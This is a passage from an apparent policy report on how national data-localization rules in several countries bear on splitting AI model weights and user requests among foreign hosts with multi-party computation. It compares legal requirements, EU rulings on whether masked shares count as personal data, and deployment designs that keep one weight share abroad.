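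Several of the strictest rules come from democracies. Independent courts may make a seizure less likely, so they belong in a planner's estimate of the yearly risk, but they don't change how many shares the government can reach. The examples below again use three independent hosts, one each in the United States, Japan and Switzerland, and a threshold of two.

### Vietnam: a duty that follows three failed requests

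Under the Government of Vietnam's *Decree 333/2026/ND-CP detailing the Law on Cybersecurity* (2026), which took effect on 19 August, the storage rule applies to a foreign company only after it has repeatedly failed to cooperate with the authorities. Article 19 requires domestic companies to store Vietnamese users' personal information in Vietnam, along with account names, times of use, card details, email addresses, phone numbers and recent login addresses. The list doesn't mention the text users type, although a user who describes her own illness to a chatbot has arguably given it personal information.

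A foreign company acquires the same duty in three steps:

1. Someone uses its service to break Vietnam's cybersecurity law.
2. The Ministry of Public Security asks the company in writing for help three times within six months, and the company doesn't fully comply.
3. The minister orders the company to store the data in Vietnam and open a branch or representative office there.

The company then has 12 months to obey. The decree covers online applications and chat services, so it would probably cover a chatbot.

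Article 19 requires companies to store data in Vietnam but not to process it there, and lets them choose how to store it as long as they can produce it promptly. A developer could therefore put a database in Hanoi and keep all three hosts abroad. The branch is the greater danger because it puts staff within reach of the Vietnamese police.

Multi-party inference makes the duty harder to avoid. If investigators ask for a user's conversation and the hosts hold only random-looking pieces of it, the developer can hand over the account details but not the text. Under the decree, incomplete compliance counts as a failure, so three such requests could lead to an order. Keeping readable conversations on a server abroad would let the developer comply, but users would lose their privacy.

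Vietnam did not enforce an earlier version of the rule for more than three years after January 2019, according to *What Do Vietnam's New Data Localization Requirements Mean for Domestic Enterprises*, by the regional law firm Tilleke & Gibbins. Bach Duong (2026), in *Vietnam to block non-compliant foreign digital platforms*, reports that another decree now lets the authorities block foreign services that refuse to store data locally or open an office.

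A third decree sets fines of up to 5 percent of the previous year's revenue for breaking the rules on sending personal data abroad. Officials can also suspend a company's transfers until it files an impact assessment, and a suspension would cut the foreign hosts off from Vietnamese users. Tilleke & Gibbins expects active enforcement to begin (*Vietnam Issues Cybersecurity and Personal Data Protection Sanctions Decree*, 2026). A developer could lose its Vietnamese business under these penalties, but none of them requires it to bring a weight share into the country.

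### Indonesia: strict for ministries, permits for banks

Indonesia's Regulation 71 of 2019 requires government institutions and the organisations they appoint to process and store personal data only in Indonesia, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2023). Private companies can generally process and store it abroad if Indonesian officials can still supervise them and enforce the law. A ministry therefore can't run its chatbot on foreign hosts, although a shop can.

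An official committee decides when the exception for unavailable storage technology applies. A ministry with plenty of disks but too few chips to run a large model would struggle to use it. The rules for public bodies are still in force, and the communications ministry (Komdigi) implements them through a 2025 regulation, *Penyelenggara Sistem Elektronik Lingkup Publik*.

Article 9 of Regulation 71 also requires a developer that makes software specially for a public body to give that body the source code and documentation. A general-purpose model probably falls outside this duty, and weights aren't source code in the usual sense. But a ministry could argue that a version retrained for its own work is custom software, and that the developer must hand over the weights because the code is useless without them. The Governments of the United States and Indonesia (2026) agreed that Indonesia won't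 demand source code or other technology from American companies as a condition of doing business, but the agreement exempts government procurement.

Banks in Indonesia need a permit from OJK, the financial regulator, to use foreign data centres. OJK (2022) defines a data centre as a facility for storing and processing data, so the rule covers a bank's computing as well as its records. OJK decides within three months of receiving a complete application. The bank must also submit a plan for placing the system in Indonesia. A developer with a permit could keep all three shares abroad for now, but it should ask the bank what the plan requires. OJK's later guideline, *Penyelenggaraan Teknologi Informasi oleh Bank Umum*, is based on the same rule.

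### Kazakhstan: a broad storage rule with loose enforcement

Kazakhstan's 2013 personal data law requires companies to store personal data in the country. AmCham Kazakhstan, a business lobby whose members include Google and Microsoft, complains in its position paper *Data Localization Requirements and Proposed Amendments* (2026) that the law does not distinguish sensitive data from ordinary data or provide for parallel copies.

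This rule covers storage, so a developer could keep its database in Almaty and its hosts abroad. But the law doesn't clearly provide for foreign copies, so it's uncertain whether the hosts may hold pieces of a request even for the few seconds they need to answer it. This uncertainty matters more under an AI law in force since January 2026, which permits AI systems only if they comply with data protection requirements, according to PwC's *The President signed the Law “On Artificial Intelligence”*.

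AmCham Kazakhstan says that enforcement has so far left global platforms room to operate, while state bodies and many corporations avoid foreign services to be safe. AmCham wants looser rules, so its admission that its members have managed under the current ones is fairly credible. Its claim that local processing is "not feasible" for advanced AI is less credible, because some of those members sell local processing for advanced AI in other countries.

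Enforcement may become easier in Kazakhstan because officials will have a list of large companies that keep their databases in other countries. Since 25 August 2026, companies that handle the data of at least 500,000 people have had to notify the government, according to Baker McKenzie's *Kazakhstan new amendments to personal data legislation* (2026). Handling restricted-access data moves a company up one size category, so a company whose chatbot has 60,000 users could also have to notify. Astana Hub, a Kazakh technology park, says the notice must give the database's location and disclose any transfers abroad.

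A draft decree would instead let most personal data leave Kazakhstan. Sensitive data could be stored in the cloud if an organisation there kept the encryption keys. Those keys would protect users' requests but have no effect on the weight shares. Neither Baker McKenzie nor Morgan Lewis' *Republic of Kazakhstan Data Protection Law* (2026) lists such a relaxation among this summer's amendments. Uzbekistan has already narrowed its local-storage requirement to biometric, genetic and telecoms customer data, according to UzDaily's *Uzbekistan Allows Offshore Storage of PayPal and Apple Pay Data* (2026).

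The draft would also exempt foreign-owned data centres in a special zone from having to install surveillance equipment or give the security services access, as long as they served nobody in Kazakhstan. A developer might consider the zone for one share of a model that serves other countries. The developer should still assume Kazakhstan could reach that share, because police can enter the building with or without surveillance equipment there.

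### Saudi Arabia: contracts for companies, approval for banks

Saudi Arabia's personal data law lets companies send data abroad under certain conditions. The kingdom published four sets of standard contract clauses for such transfers in 2024, according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026). An ordinary company can therefore use one of these sets to send requests to foreign hosts.

The Saudi Central Bank is stricter. Its 2017 cybersecurity framework tells banks to use, in principle, only cloud services located in the kingdom and to get the central bank's explicit approval for any others. The requirement covers the whole service, including the computing. The National Cybersecurity Authority's 2020 cloud controls require providers serving government bodies or critical infrastructure to run their storage, processing and disaster recovery systems in the kingdom. The authority has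 been revising its controls since 2024, so a developer should check the current edition.

Regulators enforce these rules mainly through approvals and inspections, which leave little public record. Banks that have already applied to use a foreign cloud are the best source on how often the central bank approves such requests.

### Turkish banks and Australian health records

Turkey's 2020 regulation on banks' information systems requires banks to keep their primary and secondary systems in the country. The primary systems include all the hardware, software and data that a bank needs to do its work and meet its legal duties. The secondary systems are their backups. A model that drafts advertisements might not be part of the primary systems, but one that decides on loans probably would be, so all three of its hosts would have to be in Turkey.

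The regulation also requires banks to keep their emergency backup systems in Turkey, so a bank couldn't leave an idle share of the model in Zurich as a backup. Turkey further restricts banks from sending customers' confidential information abroad, even with the customers' consent, unless the customers themselves request it.

The authorities enforce such rules. In 2016 Turkey's banking regulator refused PayPal a licence under a similar requirement for payment companies, and PayPal stopped serving Turkish customers that June. It lost the market, as LinkedIn did in Russia, but it didn't have to put its systems within the government's reach.

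Section 77 of Australia's My Health Records Act 2012 explicitly bars the operator of the national electronic health record system, and its registered repositories, portals and contractors, from holding the records abroad, processing or handling information from them abroad, or letting anyone else do so. If a company runs a portal that shows patients AI-written summaries of their records, every host running part of the model must be in Australia.

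The rule is narrow and doesn't apply to a clinic's own notes, which the clinic can send to foreign hosts if it follows ordinary privacy law. Section 77 has led to no well-known prosecutions, but a contractor that needs its registration has a strong reason to obey it.

Once the hosts are in Australia, its police and intelligence agencies can use a 2018 law that lets them order technology companies to give technical help. The law forbids orders that would create a systemic weakness. A host could argue that releasing a weight share would create one, but that argument is untested. Such powers are common, and a comparison published by Cullen International in October 2026 found that nearly all of 13 jurisdictions have some legal means of making communications apps assist criminal investigations.

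### European and American government clouds

France's SecNumCloud scheme, described earlier as a facility rule, also requires qualified providers to store and process their customers' data in the European Union and to administer their systems from there. A May 2024 law requires French state bodies that put especially sensitive data in a private cloud to protect it from access by non-EU governments.

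The shares have to stay within the EU, but they don't all have to be in one country. A developer could use one host each in France, Germany and Finland, and each government could reach only one share. But nearly all the qualified providers are French companies. If a developer hired three of them, the French government could reach three shares, even if one of the data centres were in Germany.

Courts in most EU countries can also order a service provider in another to hand over stored data in a criminal case, under an EU regulation on electronic evidence that has applied since August 2026. The provider's home authorities can object only on limited grounds. It's unclear whether a weight share would count as evidence, but a cautious planner judging this deployment would assume that one EU country could obtain shares held in the others.

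American rules vary with the sensitivity of the work. The Defense Department's standard clause for cloud contracts requires contractors to maintain government data in the United States or its outlying areas, unless the data is on the department's premises or a contracting officer authorises another location in writing. "Maintain" could refer only to storage, but the department's cloud security guide covers whole systems and requires those used for sensitive unclassified work to be in American territory or on the department's premises.

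FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for civilian agencies, has no single location rule. For the most sensitive systems, it requires data, processing and services to stay in places under American jurisdiction. A less sensitive system could use foreign hosts unless the agency's contract forbids it. The rules are effective because a provider can't easily sell to the government without approval.

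Chambers also describes newer federal rules that limit bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data to "countries of concern". A developer that wants hosts under rival governments therefore can't freely pair an American host with a Chinese one, even for private customers.

Keeping servers in the country doesn't prevent foreign governments from reaching them. In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China, working through American escorts, to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. Many of the escorts had less technical skill than the engineers they were supposed to supervise. Microsoft stopped the practice within days. If engineers in a similar position could copy files from the servers of a split model, the Chinese government could obtain shares that a localization rule had brought to America.

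### How one bank can bring in the whole model

Suppose a Turkish bank asks the developer for a loan model that runs in Turkey. The developer has so far served all its Turkish customers from abroad. It installs the whole model at a data centre in Istanbul, either in one piece or split into three shares on local servers. The machines can handle 1,000 requests a second, but the bank never sends more than 50.

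The developer is paying for machines that are 95 percent idle. Its sales staff offer the spare capacity to shops, universities and newspapers, which like the faster replies. No law requires these customers' requests to stay in Turkey. Within a year, a rule that applies to one bank has led the developer to send most of its Turkish traffic through Istanbul.

Turkey could already reach the weights when the bank was the only customer. Adding the other customers exposes their requests too, if the government can reach every local host. It also ties more of the developer's revenue to the installation, which makes it harder for the developer to leave when the government makes a new demand.

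Separate installations limit this damage. If the bank gets its own machines in Istanbul, other customers' requests stay on the foreign hosts, and the developer can close the Istanbul site without cutting those customers off. Some rules require such separation anyway. Turkey lets banks run core systems in a cloud only if the hardware is dedicated to the bank or the cloud is reserved for companies under the same regulator. The U.S. Defense Department keeps some of its cloud systems apart from those of customers outside the federal government.

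But separation doesn't protect the weights if both installations run the same model. As with the second deployment in country X, the government needs only one complete copy.

Customising the bank's model may not protect the original either. Developers often adapt a model by training a small set of extra weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If the bank's version adds 200 million weights to a model with 100 billion, anyone who takes it can remove the additions and have the original. The main model stays secret only if the bank's installation runs a different one, such as an older or smaller model whose loss the developer can accept.

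### Promises to run a model in the country

A contract can have the same effect as a processing rule. In November 2025, Microsoft announced plans to offer in-country processing of Copilot requests in 15 countries. It planned to start with Australia, Britain, India and Japan by the end of the year and add the other 11 in 2026, including Canada, Germany and the United Arab Emirates. The promise covers the computation on users' prompts and answers, so Microsoft needs working copies of the models in each country.

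Microsoft's promise covers only normal operations, so it could still send requests elsewhere in unusual conditions. This weakens the guarantee for customers, but the weights must still be kept in the country because the local machines need them for normal operations.

The promise also does not cover every model. When Anthropic became a subcontractor for Copilot in January 2026, Microsoft's documentation listed Anthropic's models as excluded.

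Many other promises cover only stored data. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, a customer who chooses a "global" deployment keeps its stored data in the selected region, but Microsoft may process requests wherever it runs the model. A regional deployment keeps the processing in the region too. Amazon's Bedrock service has a similar option that stores data in one region but can send prompts to others. OpenAI's developer documentation lists regional storage and regional processing separately, and in late 2025 several countries had only regional storage.

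A developer that offers only local storage should keep vague terms such as "data residency" out of its contract, because a customer may think they cover inference too. When a customer asks for local inference, the developer should find out which law requires it. Some customers read the rules too strictly, as AmCham Kazakhstan says state bodies there do. The developer may be able to keep its shares of the model abroad by showing these customers the text of the law.

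An American company that sells local inference in another country is still within the American government's reach. Chang (2026), in *Microsoft promotes AI sovereignty through local data*, reports that businesses and governments are weighing how much control they keep over data and models when they rely on large American cloud providers.

### Models on a customer's premises

Some customers want to run the model in their own building. Since August 2025, Google has let customers run its Gemini models in their own data centres, including on systems with no internet connection. In January 2025, OpenAI announced an agreement to install one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

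If the customer is a ministry that runs the model on its own servers, the government doesn't have to order a host to hand over the weights, because it already controls the machines. Splitting the model among three of those servers doesn't protect the weights, because the same administrators run all three. The developer then depends on contract terms or on hardware that hides the weights from the machine's owner, which a later section examines.

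An installation with no internet connection protects the customer's secrets well, but the developer can't switch the model off remotely or see whether anyone is copying the weights. When the contract ends, the developer can ask the customer to erase the weights but can't prove that no copy remains.

The table lists where each rule or promise lets the working shares be.

| Rule or promise | What it binds | May one working share stay abroad? |
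|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, Decree 333 | Storage; foreign companies only after an order | Yes, all of them |
| Indonesia, public bodies | Storage and processing | No, with a narrow exception for missing storage technology |
| Indonesia, most private companies | Officials' access and supervision | Yes, all of them |
| Indonesia, banks | Storage and processing | Only with a permit |
| Kazakhstan, personal data | Storage | Probably, but the status of foreign copies is unclear |
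| Saudi Arabia, most private companies | Conditions on transfers | Yes, all of them |
| Saudi Arabia, banks | Location of the cloud service | Only with the central bank's approval |
| Turkey, banks | Primary and backup systems | No |
| Australia, national health records | Storage and processing | No |
| France, SecNumCloud | Storage, processing and ownership | Outside France, but not outside the EU |
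| United States, sensitive defence clouds | Location of data and systems | No, unless on the department's own premises abroad |
| United States, FedRAMP's strictest level | Storage and processing | Only where the United States has jurisdiction |
| Contract for local storage | Storage | Yes, all of them |
| Contract for local inference | Processing | No |
| Full model on the customer's premises | The machines and everything on them | No |

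## Whether a masked share of a request counts as data sent abroad

Suppose a French hospital uses the model with one host each in the United States, Japan and Switzerland. A server in the hospital splits each patient's letter into shares and sends each host a share that looks like random numbers. If those numbers are personal data, the hospital has sent patients' data abroad and needs a legal basis for it. Otherwise, rules on exporting personal data may not apply to the hosts. EU institutions have answered this question in the most detail, but they don't fully agree.

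### The European conditions for split processing

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. The EDPB's *Recommendations 01/2020* (2021) advise companies on protecting personal data that they send to countries whose authorities have excessive powers to read it. One example, use case 5, is close to multi-party inference. A company splits personal data so that no recipient can reconstruct any of it alone, sends the pieces to independent processors in different jurisdictions, and merges the results. (A processor is a company that handles data on another's behalf.)

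The EDPB considers the split an effective safeguard if it meets six conditions:

| Condition | Can multi-party inference meet it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Nobody can interpret a piece or link it to a person without additional information | Yes, if names and account numbers don't travel with the pieces |
| 2. Each piece goes to a separate processor in a different jurisdiction | Yes, with one host per country |
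| 3. Joint computation reveals nothing new to any processor | Mostly, but hosts usually learn how long the request is |
| 4. The algorithm is secure against active adversaries | Yes, but many of the faster systems aren't |
| 5. Authorities can't link the pieces to a person, even with the missing pieces and other information they can be expected to have | Only if no authority can be expected to get enough pieces |
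| 6. There is no evidence that authorities collaborate in a way that would let them rebuild and abuse the data, and no country's authorities have power over all the processors | Depends on the hosts' countries and owners |

The third condition is fairly easy to fix, because the developer can pad every request to a standard length, though this wastes some computing. The fourth is harder, because an active adversary makes a server depart from the protocol, and *SecureRouter* and *SecP-Tuning* both assume that servers follow it. *WW-FL* (Marx, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for training models on data from many places, and its prototype uses software that makes the same assumption and also relies on a trusted helper. The helper is a dealer like the one described earlier, so a hospital should count it as another processor and ask which country it is in.

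The fifth condition applies to how the pieces are delivered as well as how they are stored. The EDPB warns that authorities may store encrypted data until they can decrypt it, but makes an exception for methods that no amount of computing power can break. Splitting a number into random pieces is such a method, but the internet connections that carry the pieces normally use ordinary encryption. A government that records the traffic to all three hosts and breaks the encryption ten years later can add the pieces together and read the letter.

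The sixth condition resembles the share count for weights. The United States, Japan and Switzerland help one another with criminal investigations, but this doesn't automatically disqualify them, because the EDPB is concerned with access that fails to respect the essence of people's fundamental rights. If one American company owns all three hosts, the deployment probably fails the condition, since American authorities could demand every piece. The condition refers to authorities reaching "all" the data sets, but a careful hospital should read that as "any two" when two pieces are enough to rebuild a letter.

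Regulators consider a transfer safer if it meets the six conditions, but it is still a transfer. The EDPB calls the pieces "personal data" throughout the example. It also discusses these safeguards only for countries where the usual contract terms fall short. Switzerland and Japan already have EU adequacy decisions, so the French hospital may need to rely on the example only for its American host.

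Still, splitting gives the hospital an option that ordinary AI services lack, because the EDPB could identify no effective technical safeguard against excessive government access when cloud processing needs readable data. *The Technical Fix for International Data Transfers* (2023), an article on the draft advice, however, argues that split processing doesn't easily legitimise computation at the recipient's end. A hospital that can't meet the fourth and sixth conditions would have trouble answering that criticism.

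### What the EU's highest court decided

The regulators wrote use case 5 before the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on when data is personal for its recipient, in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is an EU body that deals with failing banks. After arranging the sale of Spain's Banco Popular, it invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. Each comment carried a random 33-digit code, and only the SRB could match the codes to the commenters' names.

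The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions' use of personal data, received five complaints and reprimanded the SRB for not telling people that Deloitte might receive their data. The SRB replied that the comments weren't personal data in Deloitte's hands. The EDPS (2025) argued in court that the perspective of the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, should come first. The controller here was the SRB.

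The court sided with the SRB on the general principle and with the EDPS on the duty to inform people. It held that data with the names removed need not be personal "in all cases and for every person". It can be personal for the sender but not for a recipient who can't undo the protection or identify people by other means, such as comparing the data with other records. But the SRB's duty to name possible recipients arose when it collected the comments, which were personal data for the SRB at that point, so it didn't matter whether Deloitte could later identify the people who wrote them.

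The ruling seems to help the hosts, because Deloitte could read every comment, and a distinctive one might have identified its author, while a host that receives the number 51 as its piece of a 2 can't read anything from it. But the CJEU repeated that the information needed to identify someone doesn't have to be held by one organisation. It also held that impersonal data becomes personal, even for the organisation passing it on, when it goes to someone with reasonably likely means of identifying the person. This would apply to a host in Tokyo that might pass its piece to an authority already holding the Zurich piece.

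Whichever view prevails, the French hospital can read its own patients' letters, so it should tell patients about all three hosts when it collects their information.

### The guidance since the ruling

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, adopted on 7 July 2026, accept that data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. But under the draft, data that is personal for the organisation in charge is also personal for any company that processes it on that organisation's behalf, which is bad for hosts.

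In its draft, the EDPB contrasts two recipients. An agency that analyses customer records for a shop handles personal data, because the shop can identify the customers and decides what happens to the records. When a research institute receives patient records without names and chooses its own research, whether the records are personal data depends on whether the institute itself can identify the patients. Hosts answering a hospital's requests are much more like the agency. Under the draft, their shares of a request would be personal data even if no host could read any of it, and the EU's transfer rules would apply.

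The processor rule may not survive. According to McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), it is one of the regulators' views that don't rest on case law. Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) calls the rule striking, because the SRB case itself concerned sharing data with a processor. The EDPS had pointed out there that Deloitte worked for the SRB under a contract, but the court decided the appeal without examining that argument. The consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026.

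A host that escaped the processor rule would still have to show that nobody is reasonably likely to combine the pieces. Several passages in the draft bear on this:

- A contract forbidding hosts to pool their pieces can only supplement technical protection, because the parties can change or ignore it.
- A law against pooling counts for more, unless there is evidence that the people involved aren't restrained by it.
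- If the law gives an organisation a way to obtain the missing information, regulators should treat that as a means it is reasonably likely to use.
- Foreign intelligence agencies can be relevant even if they have no obvious motive, since motives change and are hard to prove.

These points make the assumption that hosts won't collude a legal question as well as a technical one. Three hosts in country X, all subject to orders from the same ministry, have a weak claim that their pieces of a request are anonymous. The claim is much stronger if the hosts have separate owners and operate under rival governments. Spreading the hosts out this way to protect the weights therefore also gives the developer its best argument that the pieces are anonymous.

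New legislation probably won't settle the matter soon. In its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, the European Commission proposed rewriting the definition of personal data in line with the SRB ruling. National Law Review reports that the EDPB and the EDPS voiced clear unease about this in February 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the member states agreed in October to keep the existing definition and add a provision on pseudonymisation. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so it would be risky for a developer to base a deployment on the Commission's version.

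### Is a meaningless number still personal data?

The argument for leaving pieces outside privacy law is that a host can't learn anything about the patient from its piece alone. When the hospital splits a 2 into 51, 20 and 31, the 51 fits all hundred possible values equally well, so the host holding it can't find the patient or correct her letter. IAPP's *Multiparty computation as supplementary measure and potential data anonymization tool* similarly describes the fragments from Shamir's method as containing no usable information in themselves. The CJEU has also said that some duties can't apply to an organisation that can't identify the person concerned.

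The opposing argument is that a piece may be personal data because of how the hosts use the pieces together. They hold them to process the patient's letter, and the answer may affect her treatment. The EDPB accepts that information can relate to someone through its purpose or effect as well as its content, so a random-looking number used to produce advice about her could qualify. If enough hosts added their pieces together, a computer could rebuild the letter almost instantly, so she stays anonymous only as long as they refuse to cooperate.

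Masked values raise the same problem. In the earlier multiplication, every server saw 93, which was the request, 2, minus a secret 9. A server can't recover the 2 from 93, but every server also holds one share of the 9. A lawyer who calls the pieces personal data has no obvious reason to treat the masked values differently. If the dealer keeps a record of the 9, that record is the additional information that identifies the patient's data.

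Legal scholars have mostly looked for conditions under which multi-party computation changes how the law applies. Van Haaften, Sangers and colleagues (2020), in *Coping with the General Data Protection Regulation*, argue that it may anonymise data and so relieve organisations of some of the law's burden, but only under specific conditions. Helminger and Rechberger, in *MPC in the GDPR*, propose a test for its legal effect and apply the test to concrete cases. Both approaches require a lawyer to examine the particular system, so a developer can't rely on the words "multi-party computation" in a contract.

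Practitioners tend to be more cautious. Roseman Labs' *Am I legally allowed to use sensitive data?* tells customers that secret shares are still personal data because someone can reconstruct the original. The company sells multi-party computation and would benefit from the opposite answer, which makes its advice more credible. *Secure multiparty computation (SMPC)*, guidance from the ICO, Britain's privacy regulator, presents the technique as a way to show compliance with duties on security and data minimisation. An organisation would not need to show this if splitting the data took it outside the law.

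Some cryptographers avoid the problem by keeping all the shares in the data owner's jurisdiction. Marx and colleagues note that government rules may prevent data from leaving that jurisdiction, and they don't assume that splitting the data solves this. They put each group of servers in a "trust zone" within the jurisdiction, and suggest the police, a court and a private company as three possible operators.

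That may satisfy a localization rule, but it puts secret weights at risk. Two of the three operators belong to the state, which could also give orders to the third. In the same design, central servers combine what the local groups learn and send the resulting model back to every group in split form. Each country's group then holds a complete set of shares, so any one government could rebuild the whole model.

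For now, a developer serving EU customers should treat the pieces as personal data and use the six conditions to justify sending them abroad. If regulators later accept that the pieces are anonymous, the developer will have done some unnecessary paperwork, whereas wrongly treating them as anonymous could mean that every request it sent abroad was unlawful.

Under the EDPB's 2023 guidelines, a transfer requires an exporter that is a controller or processor covered by EU law. A patient asking a chatbot about her own illness is normally neither, so if her phone splits the question into shares and sends them straight to the hosts, there may be no transfer in the legal sense. The developer may still have to follow the rest of EU privacy law. A hospital that sends the same question on her behalf, however, is an exporter.

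### China: "usable but not visible"

Chinese policy promotes what officials call privacy computing. A December 2022 policy document from the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, often called the Twenty Data Measures, encourages public bodies to share data under the principle that the original data stays in its domain and is "usable but not visible" (可用不可见). A glossary published by the National Data Administration in December 2024 defines privacy-preserving computing in similar terms and lists secret sharing among the underlying techniques.

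This support doesn't establish that split data may leave China freely. The "domain" in the slogan refers to the system of whoever holds the data, which may be a single hospital or city government, rather than to the country. The glossary explains what the technology does, but it doesn't cover foreign servers.

The wording of the Personal Information Protection Law, however, suggests that the pieces are still personal information. Article 4 excludes anonymised information from the law, but Article 73 defines anonymisation as making information impossible to link to a person and impossible to restore. Hosts can restore a letter by adding their pieces together, so the pieces aren't anonymised. They fit the law's definition of de-identified information better, because they don't identify anyone without additional information, and de-identified information is still personal information. A 2019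 national standard, GB/T 37964, supports this reading by listing a form of secret sharing as a de-identification technique.

The Cyberspace Administration's March 2024 guide to security assessments also counts data as sent abroad if it stays on a server in China but someone abroad can query or retrieve it. A regulator that defines exports this broadly is unlikely to overlook a foreign host that receives a piece of every request. A developer should therefore assume that each person whose information it splits counts towards the limits in the 2024 transfer rules, unless the Cyberspace Administration tells it otherwise.

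### Russia and India: clues from neighbouring rules

Russian law treats data as depersonalised if nobody can link it to a person without additional information. A 2013 order from Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, listed methods of depersonalising data, including "decomposition", which meant dividing a data set into parts and storing them separately. The regulator replaced the order in 2025, so a developer would need to check the current list of methods.

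Decomposition resembles secret sharing, but its parts can be readable. For example, one file might contain patients' names and another their diagnoses. A random piece of a letter reveals far less than either file, but revealing less doesn't exempt it from the law, because a 2024 amendment describes depersonalised data as personal data. The safer reading is that the foreign hosts in the Moscow example receive personal data and that the developer must notify Roskomnadzor before sending it.

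India's 2023 privacy law defines personal data as data about an individual who is identifiable "by or in relation to such data". The IT ministry's 2025 rules list encryption, obfuscation, masking and virtual tokens as ways to secure personal data, which suggests that data remains personal after a company masks it. This is weak evidence about random pieces of a request, because "masking" in Indian practice usually means hiding part of something, such as all but the last four digits of a card number. The rules don't specify whether masked data also counts as personal when it is held by a host that can't unmask it.

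These Russian and Indian texts address neighbouring questions, so a developer can use them to prepare an argument but shouldn't treat them as permission.

### Why a favourable answer may not keep the hosts abroad

If a regulator agrees that the masked share in Tokyo isn't personal data, the hospital can argue that it hasn't exported a patient's letter. But no server in France could have produced the answer alone, and an inspector enforcing a rule about where the computation happens would find that it happened in Tokyo, Zurich and an American city.

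The developer can't easily have it both ways. If the foreign hosts do nothing with the patient's letter, it has to explain how a letter in France turned into an answer. If they help to process the letter, they are doing work that the rule requires to happen in France. What the ruling is worth therefore depends on what the localization rule restricts:

| What the rule restricts | Example | Could a favourable ruling keep the hosts abroad? |
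|---|---|---|
| Sending personal data abroad | EU transfer rules | Yes |
| Sending chosen personal data and its traffic data abroad | India's Rule 13(4) | Only if the traffic data stays in India too |
| Processing personal data abroad | Indonesian public bodies | Possibly, if officials judge each server separately |
| The location of the system | Turkish banks' primary systems | No |
| The location of the computation, whatever the data | Russia's rule for favoured AI models | No |
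| The location of the computation, by contract | A promise of local inference | No, unless the customer agrees |

Indonesia's rule is the most uncertain. It applies to personal data, so an official who looked only at the foreign host's random numbers might decide that it doesn't cover that host. An official who looked at the ministry's whole request would see personal data being processed by a system that is partly abroad. The second reading fits the rule's purpose better, since a government that wants to supervise the work can't inspect a server in Zurich.

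### Questions to put to a regulator

The developer should ask the regulator before deploying anything, describe the dealer and the logs as well as the hosts, and get the answers in writing. A regulator told only that the data is "encrypted" may approve a different system from the one the developer builds.

1. Is one random-looking piece of a request personal data for the host that receives it? Does the answer change if the host acts on the customer's instructions?
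2. Does the same answer apply to masked values and to the dealer's random numbers?
3. Does it matter whether the user's own device splits the request or a server in the country does it?
4. Which hosts does the regulator assume might pool their pieces? Would it object to a common owner, or to hosts in two countries that share intelligence?
5. Does the system have to withstand hosts that break the protocol, and what proof would the regulator accept?
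6. If the pieces aren't personal data, does any other rule still require the computation, the servers or the logs to be in the country?
7. How long must each host keep its pieces, and may it delete them as soon as it has answered?
8. Would inspectors want to examine the hosts themselves? If so, could they check the system without copying the weight shares?
9. Does the answer bind the regulator and other agencies, and how much notice would the developer get before it changed?

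## Designs that keep a share outside the country

Four designs let a developer serve users in country X while keeping abroad something the model needs to run. The developer can keep all the hosts abroad, or only one host whose share the model can't run without. It can keep the whole model abroad and send it encrypted requests. Or it can bring the encrypted model into the country and keep the key abroad, although the key has to enter the country before the model can answer anything.

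### Local records and foreign hosts

The Moscow and Mumbai examples follow the first design. A local server stores the user's record and sends pieces of the request to hosts in the United States, Japan and Switzerland, which run the model together.

*PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes a way for three hosts to do this with a threshold of two and without a dealer. Each host holds two of the three pieces of every weight and of every number in the request. For example, the weight of 42 is split into 17, 88 and 37, and the request of 2 is split into 51, 20 and 31. Host 1 holds the first two pieces of each, so it computes 17 × 51 + 88 × 51 + 17 × 20 = 5,695, which wraps around to 95. Multiplying the weight by the request takes nine products of pieces, and each host computes a different three.

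| | Host 1 | Host 2 | Host 3 | Total, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of the weight | 17 and 88 | 88 and 37 | 37 and 17 | 42, counting each piece once |
| Pieces of the request | 51 and 20 | 20 and 31 | 31 and 51 | 2, counting each piece once |
| Sum of the host's three products | 95 | 28 | 61 | 84 |
| Random mask | 40 | 75 | 85 | 0 |
| Masked sum, sent to one neighbour | 35 | 3 | 46 | 84 |

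The hosts generate the masks from random seeds that they set up in advance. The masks add up to zero, so they don't change the total. For each multiplication, each host sends one message, containing its masked sum, to a neighbour. Every host then holds two of three pieces again and is ready for the next step.

Any two hosts can recover the weights, but X can't reach any shares and each host's government can reach only one. The method is secure against one curious host, as long as that host follows the protocol. *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a three-host system that also withstands cheating, which is the more realistic assumption about a host acting under government orders.

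This design satisfies a storage rule that lets requests go abroad after the local server has recorded them. It violates a processing rule, because all the computation happens abroad. It can satisfy a facility rule that covers only the database, but not one that covers every machine handling the request.

X can end the service by blocking the connection, but that doesn't give it the model. Outages are a subtler danger because the developer will want spare hosts to guard against them. The multiplication above needs all three hosts, so a power cut in Tokyo stops the service everywhere. One spare in X gives the government a single share, which is still below the threshold, but a second spare there with a different share gives it the model.

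### One indispensable share abroad

The second design puts every host but one in X and sets the threshold equal to the number of hosts. A patient's phone splits her letter among the local hosts and one host in Switzerland. The hosts exchange masked values at every layer, and her phone adds up their pieces of the answer. If the Swiss host disconnects, the local hosts have only random-looking numbers and can't answer another request.

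Keeping a share with a Swiss host lets the developer shut the model off, which it can't do when every host is local. X's government can still order the local hosts to submit its own requests, and the Swiss host may be unable to tell them from a patient's. The government can therefore use the model for a while, but it can't keep a working copy after the Swiss host stops taking part.

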